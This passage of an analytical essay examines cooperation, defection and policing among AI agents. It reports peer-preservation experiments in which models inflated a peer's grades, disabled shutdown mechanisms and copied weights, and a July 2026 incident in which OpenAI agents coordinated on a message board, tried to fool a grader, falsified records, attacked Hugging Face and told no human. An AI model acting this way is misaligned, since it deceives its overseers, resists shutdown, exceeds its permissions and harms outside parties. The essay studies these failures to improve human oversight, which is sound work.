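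The two findings are compatible because De Marzo's agents had to read everyone's opinion and answer, while agents on Moltbook could post and ignore the others. It is also unclear how independent Moltbook's agents were. Lu and colleagues flagged 66% of accounts for at least one sign of common control, such as duplicated posts, but participation was still very unequal after they removed these accounts.

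They conclude that the way agents are connected limits collective behaviour more than the agents' abilities do. Their other experiments only partly support this. In 1,040 simulations with simple rule-following agents, a norm that started among 5% of the population spread to about 91% when agents met in pairs, but to under 2% when they met in threes. In threes, the norm took off only when more agents held it at the start, reaching 97% from a start of 15%. Connections clearly matter here, but meeting in threes made it harder for a small minority to spread a norm.

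The experimenters also tested 22 language models in fixed arrangements of pairs, stars and small groups. Every model had the same score for equal participation, as expected, because the experimenters had decided who would talk to whom. But the model strongly affected whether agents adopted the norm. Under identical conditions, almost no agents running on GLM-5 adopted it, while almost all of those running on GPT-5.4 did.

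### Protecting other models from shutdown

Policing also fails if members are unwilling to act against one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models for this unwillingness, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Kahn (2026) describes the experiments in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. Each model worked for a fictional company and had to grade another model or manage the files that contained the other model's weights. Doing the job properly would get the other model shut down. Nobody asked the tested model to prevent this, and it learned about its past work with the other model from documents it came across.

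All eight models sometimes protected a peer AI by raising its grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights to another server. Some also behaved better when they thought people were watching. When Gemini 3 Flash had worked well with a peer, it disabled that peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. The models did less to protect uncooperative peers, but still protected some of them.

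Prompts can produce this kind of behaviour. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind re-examined earlier tests in which models schemed to save themselves, and found that the scheming almost disappeared when the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the work on peers, told him that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also found that a peer's presence affected how models protected themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of a peer, and in 1% when it did not.

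The researchers don't know why the models protected their AI peers. They suggested a general reluctance to harm other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity", according to Fortune (2026). These explanations predict different behaviour towards people. In later tests, four models protected a human employee from dismissal about as much as they protected an AI peer, which favours the general reluctance. The peer was passive in these experiments, so they show a disposition in individual models rather than an alliance.

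Even so, the disposition would affect a group. A company that assigns one agent to grade the others relies on it to report poor work. An agent that inflates the grades helps its fellow agents but defects against the company. If the cause is a reluctance to harm colleagues, that reluctance would also make agents worse at policing one another for the group's own benefit.

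## The OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents that were each supposed to work alone. The agents found a way to communicate, cheated on the test and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. Their messages are the fullest record so far of an AI collective that formed without anyone planning it, and they include examples of sacrifice, refusal and something like policing.

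Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13, and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. About 700 of the agents on the board took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of these ran on one unreleased research model, and nearly all the others on GPT-5.6 Sol.

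### A problem in common

The board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many of them were stuck too, because the test contained tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

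Within hours the agents could produce correct answers by cheating. But after reading a paper about the test, they believed the grader would also check how they got each answer. They spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's grader didn't have. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen an answer obtained by cheating. They thought the grader would find this in the agent's record and fail it, whatever it did afterwards.

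### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and could remove non-public information from what they published. Nearly everything they read came from July 7 or later, although agents had built an earlier board in May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until July 19. They had no access to the main model, so they couldn't rerun any of the events under different conditions.

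They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was far more than the three of them could read, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They warned that the model often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and that it might have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

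The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and found the likely author of all but one. The explanations of why agents acted as they did are less reliable, because they rest on passages that an AI selected and on what the agents wrote while reasoning, which may not show what caused their behaviour.

### Who gave the orders

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so it could do far more work before its run ended. The founder had named itself PHASEONE10841. The newcomer appears in the published record as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI removed part of its name. The founder decided that the newcomer should take over and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. In its reasoning, PHASEONE[big] called the founder its predecessor, although the founder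 was still running and later tested some of the group's results.

PHASEONE[big] went on to send hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these were about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11, when other agents were directing most of the attack.

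None of these coordinators held a formal position of authority. Policy Tensor (2026), in *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA*, compares the result to a "Big Man polity", the anthropologists' term for a community whose leader gains influence through personal effort and favours. Budgets may help to explain who took the role, as resources do in Frank's model of policing. An agent with days of work ahead of it had time to organise others, unlike an agent near its end.

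### Holds, vetoes and signatures

The agents developed rules to avoid interfering with one another's work. They used HOLD to ask others to pause and VETO to block a proposal, and an "owner" was responsible for a particular file or project. In one team, only agent B was supposed to change a certain shared file. The file disappeared, and B didn't answer messages. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what the team had done during an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and put its copy in place when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D and left the new file alone.

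A veto could also keep an agent from harming outsiders. One agent asked the board for consent to email a stranger and request access to some data. Another agent, which had probably itself taken part in the attack, vetoed the email as manipulative, and the first agent dropped the idea.

Other cases went worse. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and then went ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that had ignored requests to pause while its programs were blocking others' work.

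These rules worked only when agents chose to follow them. Wijk and colleagues describe complaints, warnings and pressure, but no case in which agents punished a member for breaking a rule. Honeybee workers enforce limits on reproduction by eating eggs that other workers lay, but the agents on the board had no comparable way to enforce their rules.

Signed messages came closest to enforcement. Anyone could post under any name, and on July 13 an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action that nobody wanted. One of that day's coordinators then began signing its messages cryptographically so that others could check that they all came from the same sender. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys to verify their signatures, and together they had sent 429 signed messages. A signature helps only if someone checks it, as with the chemicals on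 a queen ant's eggs, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking its signature.

### Agents with little left to lose

Some experiments could give the group useful information about how to cheat but might crash the agent that ran them or make it fail its task. On July 9, an agent called 53927 agreed to run one of these experiments and promised to report back, but never did. Within about ten minutes, other agents had concluded that its run was over for good and told everyone not to repeat the test.

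PHASEONE[big] often assigned a long-running agent to recruit volunteers. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and they could be insistent. One agent, KAM1196A, had promised to take part in an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, reasoning that "We should obey collective." It then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. Another agent replied that KAM1196A was already poisoned and had no score to lose, that the information would "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness and the value to others favoured going ahead. It concluded, "We'll honor." It apparently complied, though the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

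An agent called EARLY[big] had a very large budget left, which made its decision harder. It was also poisoned, and it worried that ending its run would forfeit its chance of passing. Others urged it to go ahead, and it agreed, reasoning that its prospects might already be close to zero. The investigators ran out of time before they could find out what happened next.

How much concern for others does a sacrifice like this require? Let $p$ be an agent's estimate of its chance of passing if it refuses. Suppose that volunteering costs it that chance and raises the chances of $n$ other agents by $b$ each. If the agent gives another agent's success a fraction $s$ of the weight that it gives its own, it should volunteer when

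$snb > p$

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule. If 300 agents would each gain one percentage point, $nb$ is 3. An agent that expects a 2% chance of passing should then volunteer if it gives others at least 0.7% of the weight it gives itself, while one that expects a 90% chance would have to give them at least 30%. In the recruiter's message to KAM1196A, "no score to lose" lowers $p$ and "save hundreds" raises $nb$, so both phrases favor volunteering.

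Sacrifice by poisoned agents is therefore weak evidence of strong loyalty. These agents were also mistaken about $p$. The grader would have accepted the answers they already had, so they gave up a good chance of passing because of a false belief the whole group shared.

Agent 49903 had more to lose, and it backed out of an experiment it had planned on the grader. It had been the first to propose this kind of experiment, and several other agents had then tried it. Near the end of its own run, 49903 prepared a more ambitious version, then estimated that the experiment carried a risk of more than 10%, and perhaps more than 20%, to its own task and would help in less than 5% of cases. Minutes before submitting its answer, it deleted what it had prepared. 49903 defected from the board only in the mild sense that it departed from what the group was doing. It had shared its idea freely, and other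 agents went on using it.

### No free-riding noticed

Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any agent working only on its own task while encouraging others to do the work that helped everyone. Agents preferred work that might help with their own tasks, and a small fraction never worked on anything else, but most shared their discoveries without asking for anything in return. They rarely made explicit trades, in which one agent offered help on condition of getting the same help back.

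This contrasts with the public-goods games, in which some reasoning models contributed very little. The board may have had few free-riders partly because agents had so little to gain from free-riding. A player who puts a token in the common pot gives it up, while an agent that posts a finding still has the finding. A free-rider on the board would also have done little damage, since reading a message doesn't use it up. The conflicts that the investigators and OpenAI describe mostly arose over things that agents could spoil or block for one another, such as shared files and queues.

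### Why agents joined the attack

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began joined the attack. The investigators had an AI read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag the motives in their reasoning. An agent could have several tags, and the investigators did not check the tags in detail.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
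| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Access or resources that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent was being tested on | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

At least 54 of the 100 agents had neither the tag for helping peers nor the tag for assignments. When the AI picked a single main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the grader for about 60% and getting solutions or records for about 30%. Most agents therefore had a reason to join that came from their own task. This reason is hard to separate from concern for the group, however, because information about the grader would have helped nearly everyone on the board.

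Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond what they had been asked to do. One acknowledged this and continued anyway, because "task impossible, peers doing it." Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines out of concern for the harm it could do, but kept using the access it had gained. The investigators describe only one agent that refused to take part. It concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and that it should stay away.

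That agent defected from the board by refusing, while the agents that joined defected from OpenAI. The refusal had little effect on the attack because the agent only kept out of it. An AI search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. A few agents instead raised their concerns on the message board, whose members were causing the problem.

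### A social entity or a tribe?

In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) argues that the agents created a higher-level social entity, which he calls "the Board" to distinguish it from the software that held the messages. His grounds are that nobody set the entity up, its projects and conventions outlasted individual agents, it contained different roles, and its members treated its rules and commitments as reasons to act. KAM1196A is his best example, because another agent could hold it to its promise even while it hesitated.

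These features are real, but they aren't enough to make a group with a goal. A queue at a bus stop also forms without a designer, survives as people come and go, and gives each person a reason to wait their turn. Grinbaum makes the same comparison and accepts that the Board doesn't meet philosophers' usual requirements for a group agent. Its membership kept changing, its boundaries were loose, and it had no single procedure for making decisions.

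He also warns against treating the group as a character in a story. His title refers to an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon, binding themselves to a common plan. The agents had no such founding moment, since the first message on the board only asked for help, another board already existed, and the rules came later. Yet within days journalists were calling them a swarm, a quasi-government and a hive mind. Such descriptions make the events easier to follow, but Grinbaum worries that blaming the collective will draw attention away from the people who built and supervised the agents.

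Michael Morris, who studies the psychology of groups, argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026) that the agents acted as a tribe and not as a swarm. Members of a tribe build up shared knowledge, whereas members of a swarm react to their neighbours, as birds in a flock do. In his account of human evolution, people first imitated their peers, then copied those with prestige and made sacrifices for the group, and finally maintained institutions that preserved the community. He thinks the agents went through the same steps in a few days.

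Agents visibly copied one another's conventions, which is good evidence for imitation. The evidence for the sequence is weaker, because the founder handed its work to a successor on the morning of July 9, around the time of the earliest risky experiments and before most of the group's conventions existed. Prestige doesn't seem to explain the sacrifices either, because the recruiters appealed mainly to how little the volunteers had to lose. As Grinbaum points out, the agents had learned words such as "veto", "owner" and "commitment" from human writing. They didn't have to invent the institutions those words describe step by step, as our ancestors did.

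Morris also compares the agents' attempts to falsify their records with the way communities present a flattering version of their past. But in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated grader and showed little interest in how people would judge them.

### Or many similar agents with the same problem?

A simpler explanation is that nearly identical agents were stuck in the same way and kept having the same ideas. Some of the best evidence for this is that agents repeatedly invented the same things independently. When PHASEONE10841 founded the main board, it didn't know that other agents had started a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents separately thought of a personal mailbox. Newcomers also understood messages that would have baffled an outsider, probably because they ran on the same model and were working on similar tasks.

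The agents' similarity explains well why the group formed and what its members wanted, but it explains less well what each agent did from hour to hour. Copies that only had the same idea would all have done the same work, a problem PHASEONE[big] noticed when it complained of "too many duplicate efforts". An observer could not have predicted that one agent would recruit volunteers while another guarded a file without knowing what other agents had asked them to do.

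A shared problem also doesn't explain why agents helped with tasks that weren't theirs, but training may be part of the reason. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams, and it believes unauthorised communication began when agents extended this habit to situations where they had no team. An agent that has learned to help its teammates may also help agents it doesn't know on a message board.

### Did the group act as one agent?

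One test for collective agency is to see what an observer could have predicted by assuming only that the group wanted to get past the grader. The observer could have predicted that hundreds of agents would abandon other projects when the attack offered a new source of information, and that PHASEONE[big] would lose interest when agents found no link between Hugging Face and the test. A model of the individual agents predicts much the same behaviour, because nearly every stuck agent wanted to get past the grader before it found the board. OpenAI had not given the agents this goal, but each could arrive at it alone.

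The two models differ more in what they predict after a disruption, and two large disruptions occurred. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on July 6 while repairing its systems, and agents had built a new one by July 8. A technical report by OpenAI states that the agents that built the new board ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier board existed. The rebuilding resembles a single agent recovering from an injury, but the tendency to build boards could have survived in the model's weights without any group surviving.

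The other disruption came at about 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside the group shut them down. They included all eleven agents that the analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity fell sharply but didn't end. By July 13 another agent was coordinating the work, and others had returned to an earlier project. The organisation could therefore survive the loss of its leaders to some extent. The attack had also produced little of use by then, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from losing the coordinators.

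A better test would be to tell the agents that the grader accepts any correct answer. If the agents only wanted to pass, they should then submit their answers and leave, but if the group had acquired a further goal, such as gaining ever more access for its members, they should keep working. OpenAI gives some reason to take the possibility of such a goal seriously, since it found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were pursuing whatever might be useful to the collective. Such a goal would also explain why 66 agents wanted shared access or resources. But they may have wanted access only to beat the grader, and the investigators could not run this test without the main model.

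The group had much cooperation and a fair amount of conflict, so it belongs among what Queller and Strassmann call societies. It lacked the near-unanimous cooperation they expect of an organism.

### Did anything reproduce?

For the board to be a unit of selection, boards would have to leave descendants that inherited their traits. Several boards existed in July, and one attracted far more agents than the others. But attracting agents isn't the same as reproducing, and Wijk and colleagues describe no board that gave rise to another. The agents didn't reproduce either, since OpenAI started each of them.

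Conventions came much closer to evolving. The agent that made the first known mailbox, on July 9, never received a message in it. About five hours later, another agent found the main list of messages too long to handle and created its own mailbox, which others used. More agents copied the idea, and one later mailbox collected 124 entries. Message signing also spread to agents that discovered the board after July 13. Conventions varied, and agents copied the useful ones more often, so a kind of selection could act on them, as it does on habits in a human culture. That selection would make the conventions better at spreading, but it wouldn't make the board a Darwinian individual.

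Agents could also inherit tendencies through the model's weights. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. If agents that got help from a board scored higher, training would have strengthened the tendency to look for one, and every later instance would have inherited it. But if training scored each agent separately, it would not have favoured sacrifice in the same way, because an agent that wrecks its own run gets a low score however much it helps the others. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the main model and encrypted its weights, so the model could no longer pass on either tendency to new instances.

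## Whether humans can police a collective of AI agents

Suppose a team of AI agents is cheating on a test and one of them tells the developer. That agent has defected from its team but cooperated with the developer, while an agent that keeps quiet has done the opposite. People who talk about preventing defection among AI agents therefore have to say whose goal the agents would be defecting from.

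Policing among agents can make a collective safer or more dangerous, depending on which norm the agents enforce. On the message board of July 2026, one agent protected a stranger by vetoing another agent's manipulative email to them. Recruiters also pressed a third agent to keep its promise to the collective, which helped a group that was trying to fool its developer.

Groups also become individuals partly by suppressing defection. A developer who trains agents to stop every departure from the team's plan gets a more reliable team while the plan is good, but no agent on the team will resist if the plan turns bad. People may therefore want agents to remain able to defect from their group, even though such agents will sometimes abandon a good plan by mistake.

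### What police need

Animals that police one another well have a stake in the outcome, know who is defecting, can act against defectors, and lose little by doing so. Humans policing AI agents meet some of these conditions better than honeybees do and others much worse.

| | Honeybee workers | People overseeing AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | Workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons | The public has a large stake, but a developer may gain by letting agents carry on |
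| Information | Worker-laid eggs usually differ detectably from the queen's | The records are too long to read, and agents may have altered them |
| Power | A worker can eat an egg | An operator can stop every agent on its own computers, but not copies that others run |
| Cost | Eating an egg takes little effort | Checking takes labour and computing power, and a halt interrupts useful work |

A company's incentive to halt its agents is weaker than it looks, because the company bears most of the losses while other people get much of the benefit. American politicians disagree about who should make the decision. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that one bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or stopped, while another would leave the decision to the companies.

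Humans' clearest advantage is power. They can stop a thousand agents at once or restore a collective to an earlier state, which no bee can do to its colony. But this power is useful only while people can use it without doing too much harm to themselves. If people and AI became parts of one individual, as Rainey suggests they might, switching off the AI would injure the people too.

### How much can people read?

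A person who reads one message a minute for eight hours a day gets through 2,400 messages in five days. The agents on the July board sent more than 70,000 messages and files in a little over five days, so one reader would have seen about 3% of them. Thirty readers could have roughly kept up, and a large company can afford to pay that many.

But the messages were only a small part of the record. A transcript of a million tokens contains very roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading one transcript that long for each of the board's 1,200 agents would take one person 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work. Many of the real transcripts were longer, and OpenAI had started tens of thousands of other agents.

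People can find common activity by reading a small random sample of messages, but they may miss something rare. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the afternoon of July 11, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who picked five at random that afternoon would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one about the attack. If only ten of the 70,000 messages had mentioned a plan, someone who read 2,400 at random would have had about a 29% chance of seeing at least one of the ten.

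Human readers could therefore notice what a collective does openly and on a large scale, if they know where its members talk and understand the jargon. They would probably miss a small group within it.

Humans also need accurate records to police a collective of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents showed no apparent interest in altering the record of their own reasoning, but future agents might.

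### Police from outside the group

Honeybee workers belong to the colony they police and share genes with the offspring they protect. Humans policing AI agents are more like a soybean plant, which polices bacteria of a different species that live in lumps on its roots called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Making nitrogen compounds takes energy that the bacteria could use to multiply, so a strain that takes the food without supplying nitrogen could spread.

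Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether soybeans punish such free-riding in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (2003). They replaced the air around a normally cooperative strain with argon and oxygen, so that it could supply almost no nitrogen. They tested this on whole plants, half of a plant's roots and single nodules. In each case, the bacteria that supplied no nitrogen reproduced only about half as successfully as those that did. The plants seemed to restrict the oxygen supply to unproductive nodules.

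A penalty of this size can sustain cooperation only if cooperating reduces a strain's descendants by less than the penalty does. Suppose sanctions cut the descendants of a strain that doesn't work from 100 to 50. A hard-working strain will then spread if it leaves 70 descendants, but not if it leaves 40.

The plant withholds resources from a nodule that fails to supply nitrogen, and it doesn't need to understand the bacteria inside to do so. The bacteria in this experiment fared worse even though they hadn't caused the failure. An operator could likewise renew the AI teams whose work is good and end the others without reading their messages, and ending a team also saves money.

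The method has two weaknesses when people apply it to AI. The first is that people sometimes have to rely on what the agents report. A plant uses the nitrogen itself, so bacteria can't satisfy it with a false report. A company gets similarly direct evidence when it runs a finished program, but not when it receives only the agents' assurance that the program is secure. The second weakness is that the method ignores harm to others, since a plant has no reason to care what its bacteria do to other plants. OpenAI's agents in July could produce correct answers while attacking another company, and an overseer who judged them only by their answers would have rewarded them.

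A plant also sanctions whole nodules, so if one nodule contains both working and idle strains of bacteria, the idle strains can share the food the plant provides in return for the others' work. Likewise, if humans judged teams of AI agents by their results, a few defectors in a productive team would survive.

### Limiting copies and resources

Telomeres limit how often a cell can divide, whether or not it is cancerous. An operator can similarly limit how many agents run, how long they run, and what they can access. The operator doesn't need to spot defectors to apply these limits. The limits also keep humans in charge of reproduction, which a collective needs to become a Darwinian individual.

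OpenAI adopted a strict limit of this kind in October 2026, when it announced that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) describes this as a response to a series of incidents.

Critics can object that such limits burden honest agents as much as dishonest ones, since an agent without internet access can't look up a manual. Limits can also fail. OpenAI meant to isolate the July agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate. An operator therefore also needs to be able to stop agents that have got past a limit.

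OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central halt system that tracks every research job that runs a model, including training and evaluation, and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, the models' output stops. This is better than cell suicide, which depends on the damaged cell to kill itself.

But the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the run, so a faster switch doesn't shorten the time people take to decide. In an incident on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training managed to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If someone had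 decided to stop the run when the alert was acknowledged, a 35-second halt would have limited the agent's access to about 16 minutes instead of about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

A developer's halt system also can't reach agents on other people's hardware. Stan says experts doubt that any single switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centres and the developer may not control all of them. Engineers also build these data centres to keep working when one part fails. If the weights are public, nobody can recall them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats containment as one of several layers of defence, with testing and monitoring added when staff use a model and protections against misuse added when the public does. Using several layers is sensible, but they help less if the same mistake defeats all of them.

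### Removing the defectors that show

People who remove misbehaving AI agents could leave behind the ones that resist removal, just as doctors who treat a tumour with one drug may leave behind the cells that resist it.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of an agent. Of these, 890 are honest, 100 defect in ways an inspector can detect, and 10 defect undetectably. The inspector removes the 100, which cuts the share of defectors from 11% to 1.1%. But if defectors leave 20% more copies per round than honest versions, they will be more common after 14 rounds than they were before the inspection, and another inspection will find none of them.

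The result depends on the 20% advantage from defecting. Without it, hidden defectors would stay at 1.1%. Developers should therefore try to remove the gain from defecting as well as the defectors, for example by not using a score that cheating can raise to choose which versions to copy. Selection also requires something to pass from one round to the next, so stopping an agent has no selective effect if its successors come from the same unchanged weights and inherit no notes.

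The economist Sylvain Chassang argues in *Interactive Alignment* (2026) that weak safeguards are dangerous for the same reason as weak doses of antibiotics, which don't stop ordinary bacteria but still give resistant ones an advantage. An agent that keeps meeting safeguards without being contained can learn how to get past them. Through files and prompts, other agents can then pick up what it learned, much as bacteria pass resistance genes to unrelated bacteria. Chassang concludes that laboratories with poor security put everyone else at risk, and that experiments designed to find ways around safeguards need oversight in proportion to the abilities they might produce.

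One could object that this argument would discourage testing, and a developer that never tests its safeguards won't know which ones are weak. Chassang replies that medical researchers deliberately breed resistant microbes in containment to learn what to expect. For AI, containment would have to include the records as well as the agents, since a successor agent can learn from a transcript.

### Rewarding agents that report

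Members of a collective know far more about it than any human outside it. Yet none of the agents on the July board told a human what was happening. Some considered doing so but saw no way to, which is the easiest obstacle to remove. Others considered it but didn't think it was their task, and rewards might change that.

Suppose a report earns an agent $R$ points in training if people confirm it and loses it $F$ points if it is false. Reporting also costs the agent $L$ points, because it gives up whatever it would have gained from the group's plan. If the agent thinks the report has a probability $q$ of being right, training favours reporting when

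$qR - (1-q)F > L$

With a reward of 10, a penalty of 5 for a false alarm and a loss $L$ of 2, the agent should report if it is at least 47% sure. The threshold falls to 20% without the penalty and rises to 73% with a penalty of 20. A developer can therefore reduce false alarms only by letting more real problems go unreported. The group can also discourage reporting by raising $L$, for instance by refusing to help known informers.

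Large conspiracies look very fragile if their members decide independently whether to report them. If a plan involves 100 agents and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 87%. But copies of one model in similar positions tend to decide alike. In the extreme case, either all 100 report or none do, and the chance of any report falls to 2%. The silence of 1,200 agents in July, nearly all running on one model, suggests that their decisions were far from independent or that each was very unlikely to report.

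False alarms are a further problem, because serious defection may be rare. Suppose 10 agents in 10,000 are defecting, and informers report all 10 but also wrongly report 1% of the others. People would receive about 110 reports, of which only 10 were right. Checking 110 agents is still much easier than checking 10,000.

More worryingly, an agent might tempt another into breaking a rule in order to report it. A developer would have to refuse rewards for violations that the informer helped cause, and these might be hard to identify. Informers might also protect their peers. In the peer-preservation experiments, models raised one another's grades without being asked, so a reward for informing would have to outweigh that disposition. Those experiments offered no reward for honest grading, and it would be useful to repeat them with one.

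Chassang compares AI agents to insurgents hiding in a civilian population. Counterinsurgency research has found that civilians give more information when the authorities provide them with security and useful services. He proposes training agents to recognise problematic behaviour in others, keep the evidence and explain it concisely to humans or other agents. He treats this as a separate goal because reporting remains useful even when the agents' other objectives change.

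### Who polices the overseers?

AI overseers can read as fast as AI agents write, so they can keep up with the volume, but they already use substantial computing power. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. The monitoring covers training and evaluation with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and all use of the newer Astra.

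A developer that skipped this monitoring could run 20% more agents for the same money and still benefit from its competitors' efforts to prevent a disaster. Brandvain and Wade's model has the same free-rider problem, since its "civilians" benefit from the work of the police. Public rules could remove the advantage by requiring every developer to pay for monitoring.

Overseers can also fail in the same way as the agents they watch. An overseer that is a copy of the same model may share their blind spot, or it may adopt their point of view, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did when it analysed the July transcripts. Another AI could check the overseer, but someone would then have to check that AI too.

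Chassang shows how such a chain can break down. In his model, agents run farms that grow either barley or hops, and each needs a partner with the other crop to make beer. An agent can give its beer to humans or use it to expand and found more farms like its own. Generosity slows expansion, so selection favors less generous agents. Agents can counter this by refusing to trade with partners who don't share with humans.

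Suppose some agents share, and enforcers trade only with those who share. Now add agents that trade only with enforcers, and so on up to some highest level. Nobody checks whether agents at the top follow their own rule. An agent that stops following it loses no partners and may gain some, so agents at the top have no incentive to keep the rule. Once that rule is gone, the one below it becomes the top rule and can disappear the same way. Chassang proved that no finite chain of such rules can keep agents sharing in a way that is stable against these changes.

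A rule that refers to itself avoids this problem. An agent can refuse every partner that doesn't share, doesn't enforce, or doesn't have this same rule. Any agent that weakens the rule then loses its trade with everyone who still follows it. Chassang proved that a population of such agents can drive out rare defectors, but they fail once defectors are common. If the enforcers give away half their beer, and each type trades only with its own kind, the expansion rates are

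$0.5(1-u)$ for enforcers and $u$ for selfish agents

where $u$ is the selfish share of the population. With 30% selfish agents, the enforcers expand faster (0.35 against 0.30). With 40%, they expand more slowly (0.30 against 0.40). The balance tips at one third, and repeated small mutations will eventually carry a finite population past that point.

He therefore designed "pragmatic" enforcers, which fully share and fully refuse trade only when they are in a large majority. He then tested all four designs with real language-model agents. Each simulation ran for 100 rounds with 100 farms, whose trading partners could read their written principles. In every round, 40 farms closed, and each new farm inherited its founder's principles. The agents also revised their principles to improve production. The figures are averages over ten runs.

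| Initial principles | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99.1% |
| Share, and refuse those who don't | 21.6% | 3,412 | 91.8% |
| Also refuse those without this rule | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic version | 33.0% | 4,334 | 76.5% |

The self-referring rule gave humans a larger share of the beer than simple enforcement did, but hardly any more beer in total, because the agents turned down so many trades. The pragmatic agents refused about as many trades but gave humans about a quarter more beer. Sharing still declined in every condition, and under the first three designs it averaged only about 6% in the last 20 rounds. The agents' commitments to humans became weaker or more conditional, or were replaced by advice about seeds, but the agents seldom became openly selfish.

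These results show that agents can police one another on humans' behalf for a while, though Chassang deliberately used high rates of replacement and rewriting, which probably sped up the decline. In the theoretical version of the pragmatic design, agents give humans nothing while they are in a minority, so people couldn't tell from their behaviour whether they were waiting to be in the majority or had become selfish. Chassang also assumes that agents can read one another's true principles and that production stays spread among many agents. The second assumption matters because refusing to trade with a firm would achieve nothing if it could make all its own beer.

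His model leaves humans out of the policing, and adding them would help with the unravelling. A human at the top of the chain doesn't hold that position through success in the agents' market, so selection among agents can't erode the top rule. The human's workload could also be modest. If an AI overseer flagged 1% of 70,000 messages, a person could read the 700 in a day and a half. The person would still have to read some unflagged messages, because an overseer that fails to flag something important looks the same as one with nothing to flag.

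Chassang suggests another safeguard, based on the antibiotics that doctors hold in reserve. If developers kept some of their most capable models out of general use, widely deployed agents would have had no chance to adapt to them. But keeping a good model off the market is expensive, and a reserve model could have faults that nobody has had much chance to discover.

### Rules that the members enforce

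Some human groups police themselves without a central authority. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied villages that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation for centuries, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight principles that the successful ones tended to follow. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade citizens to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official could fine anyone who broke the rule and keep half the money, so the official had a reason to enforce it.

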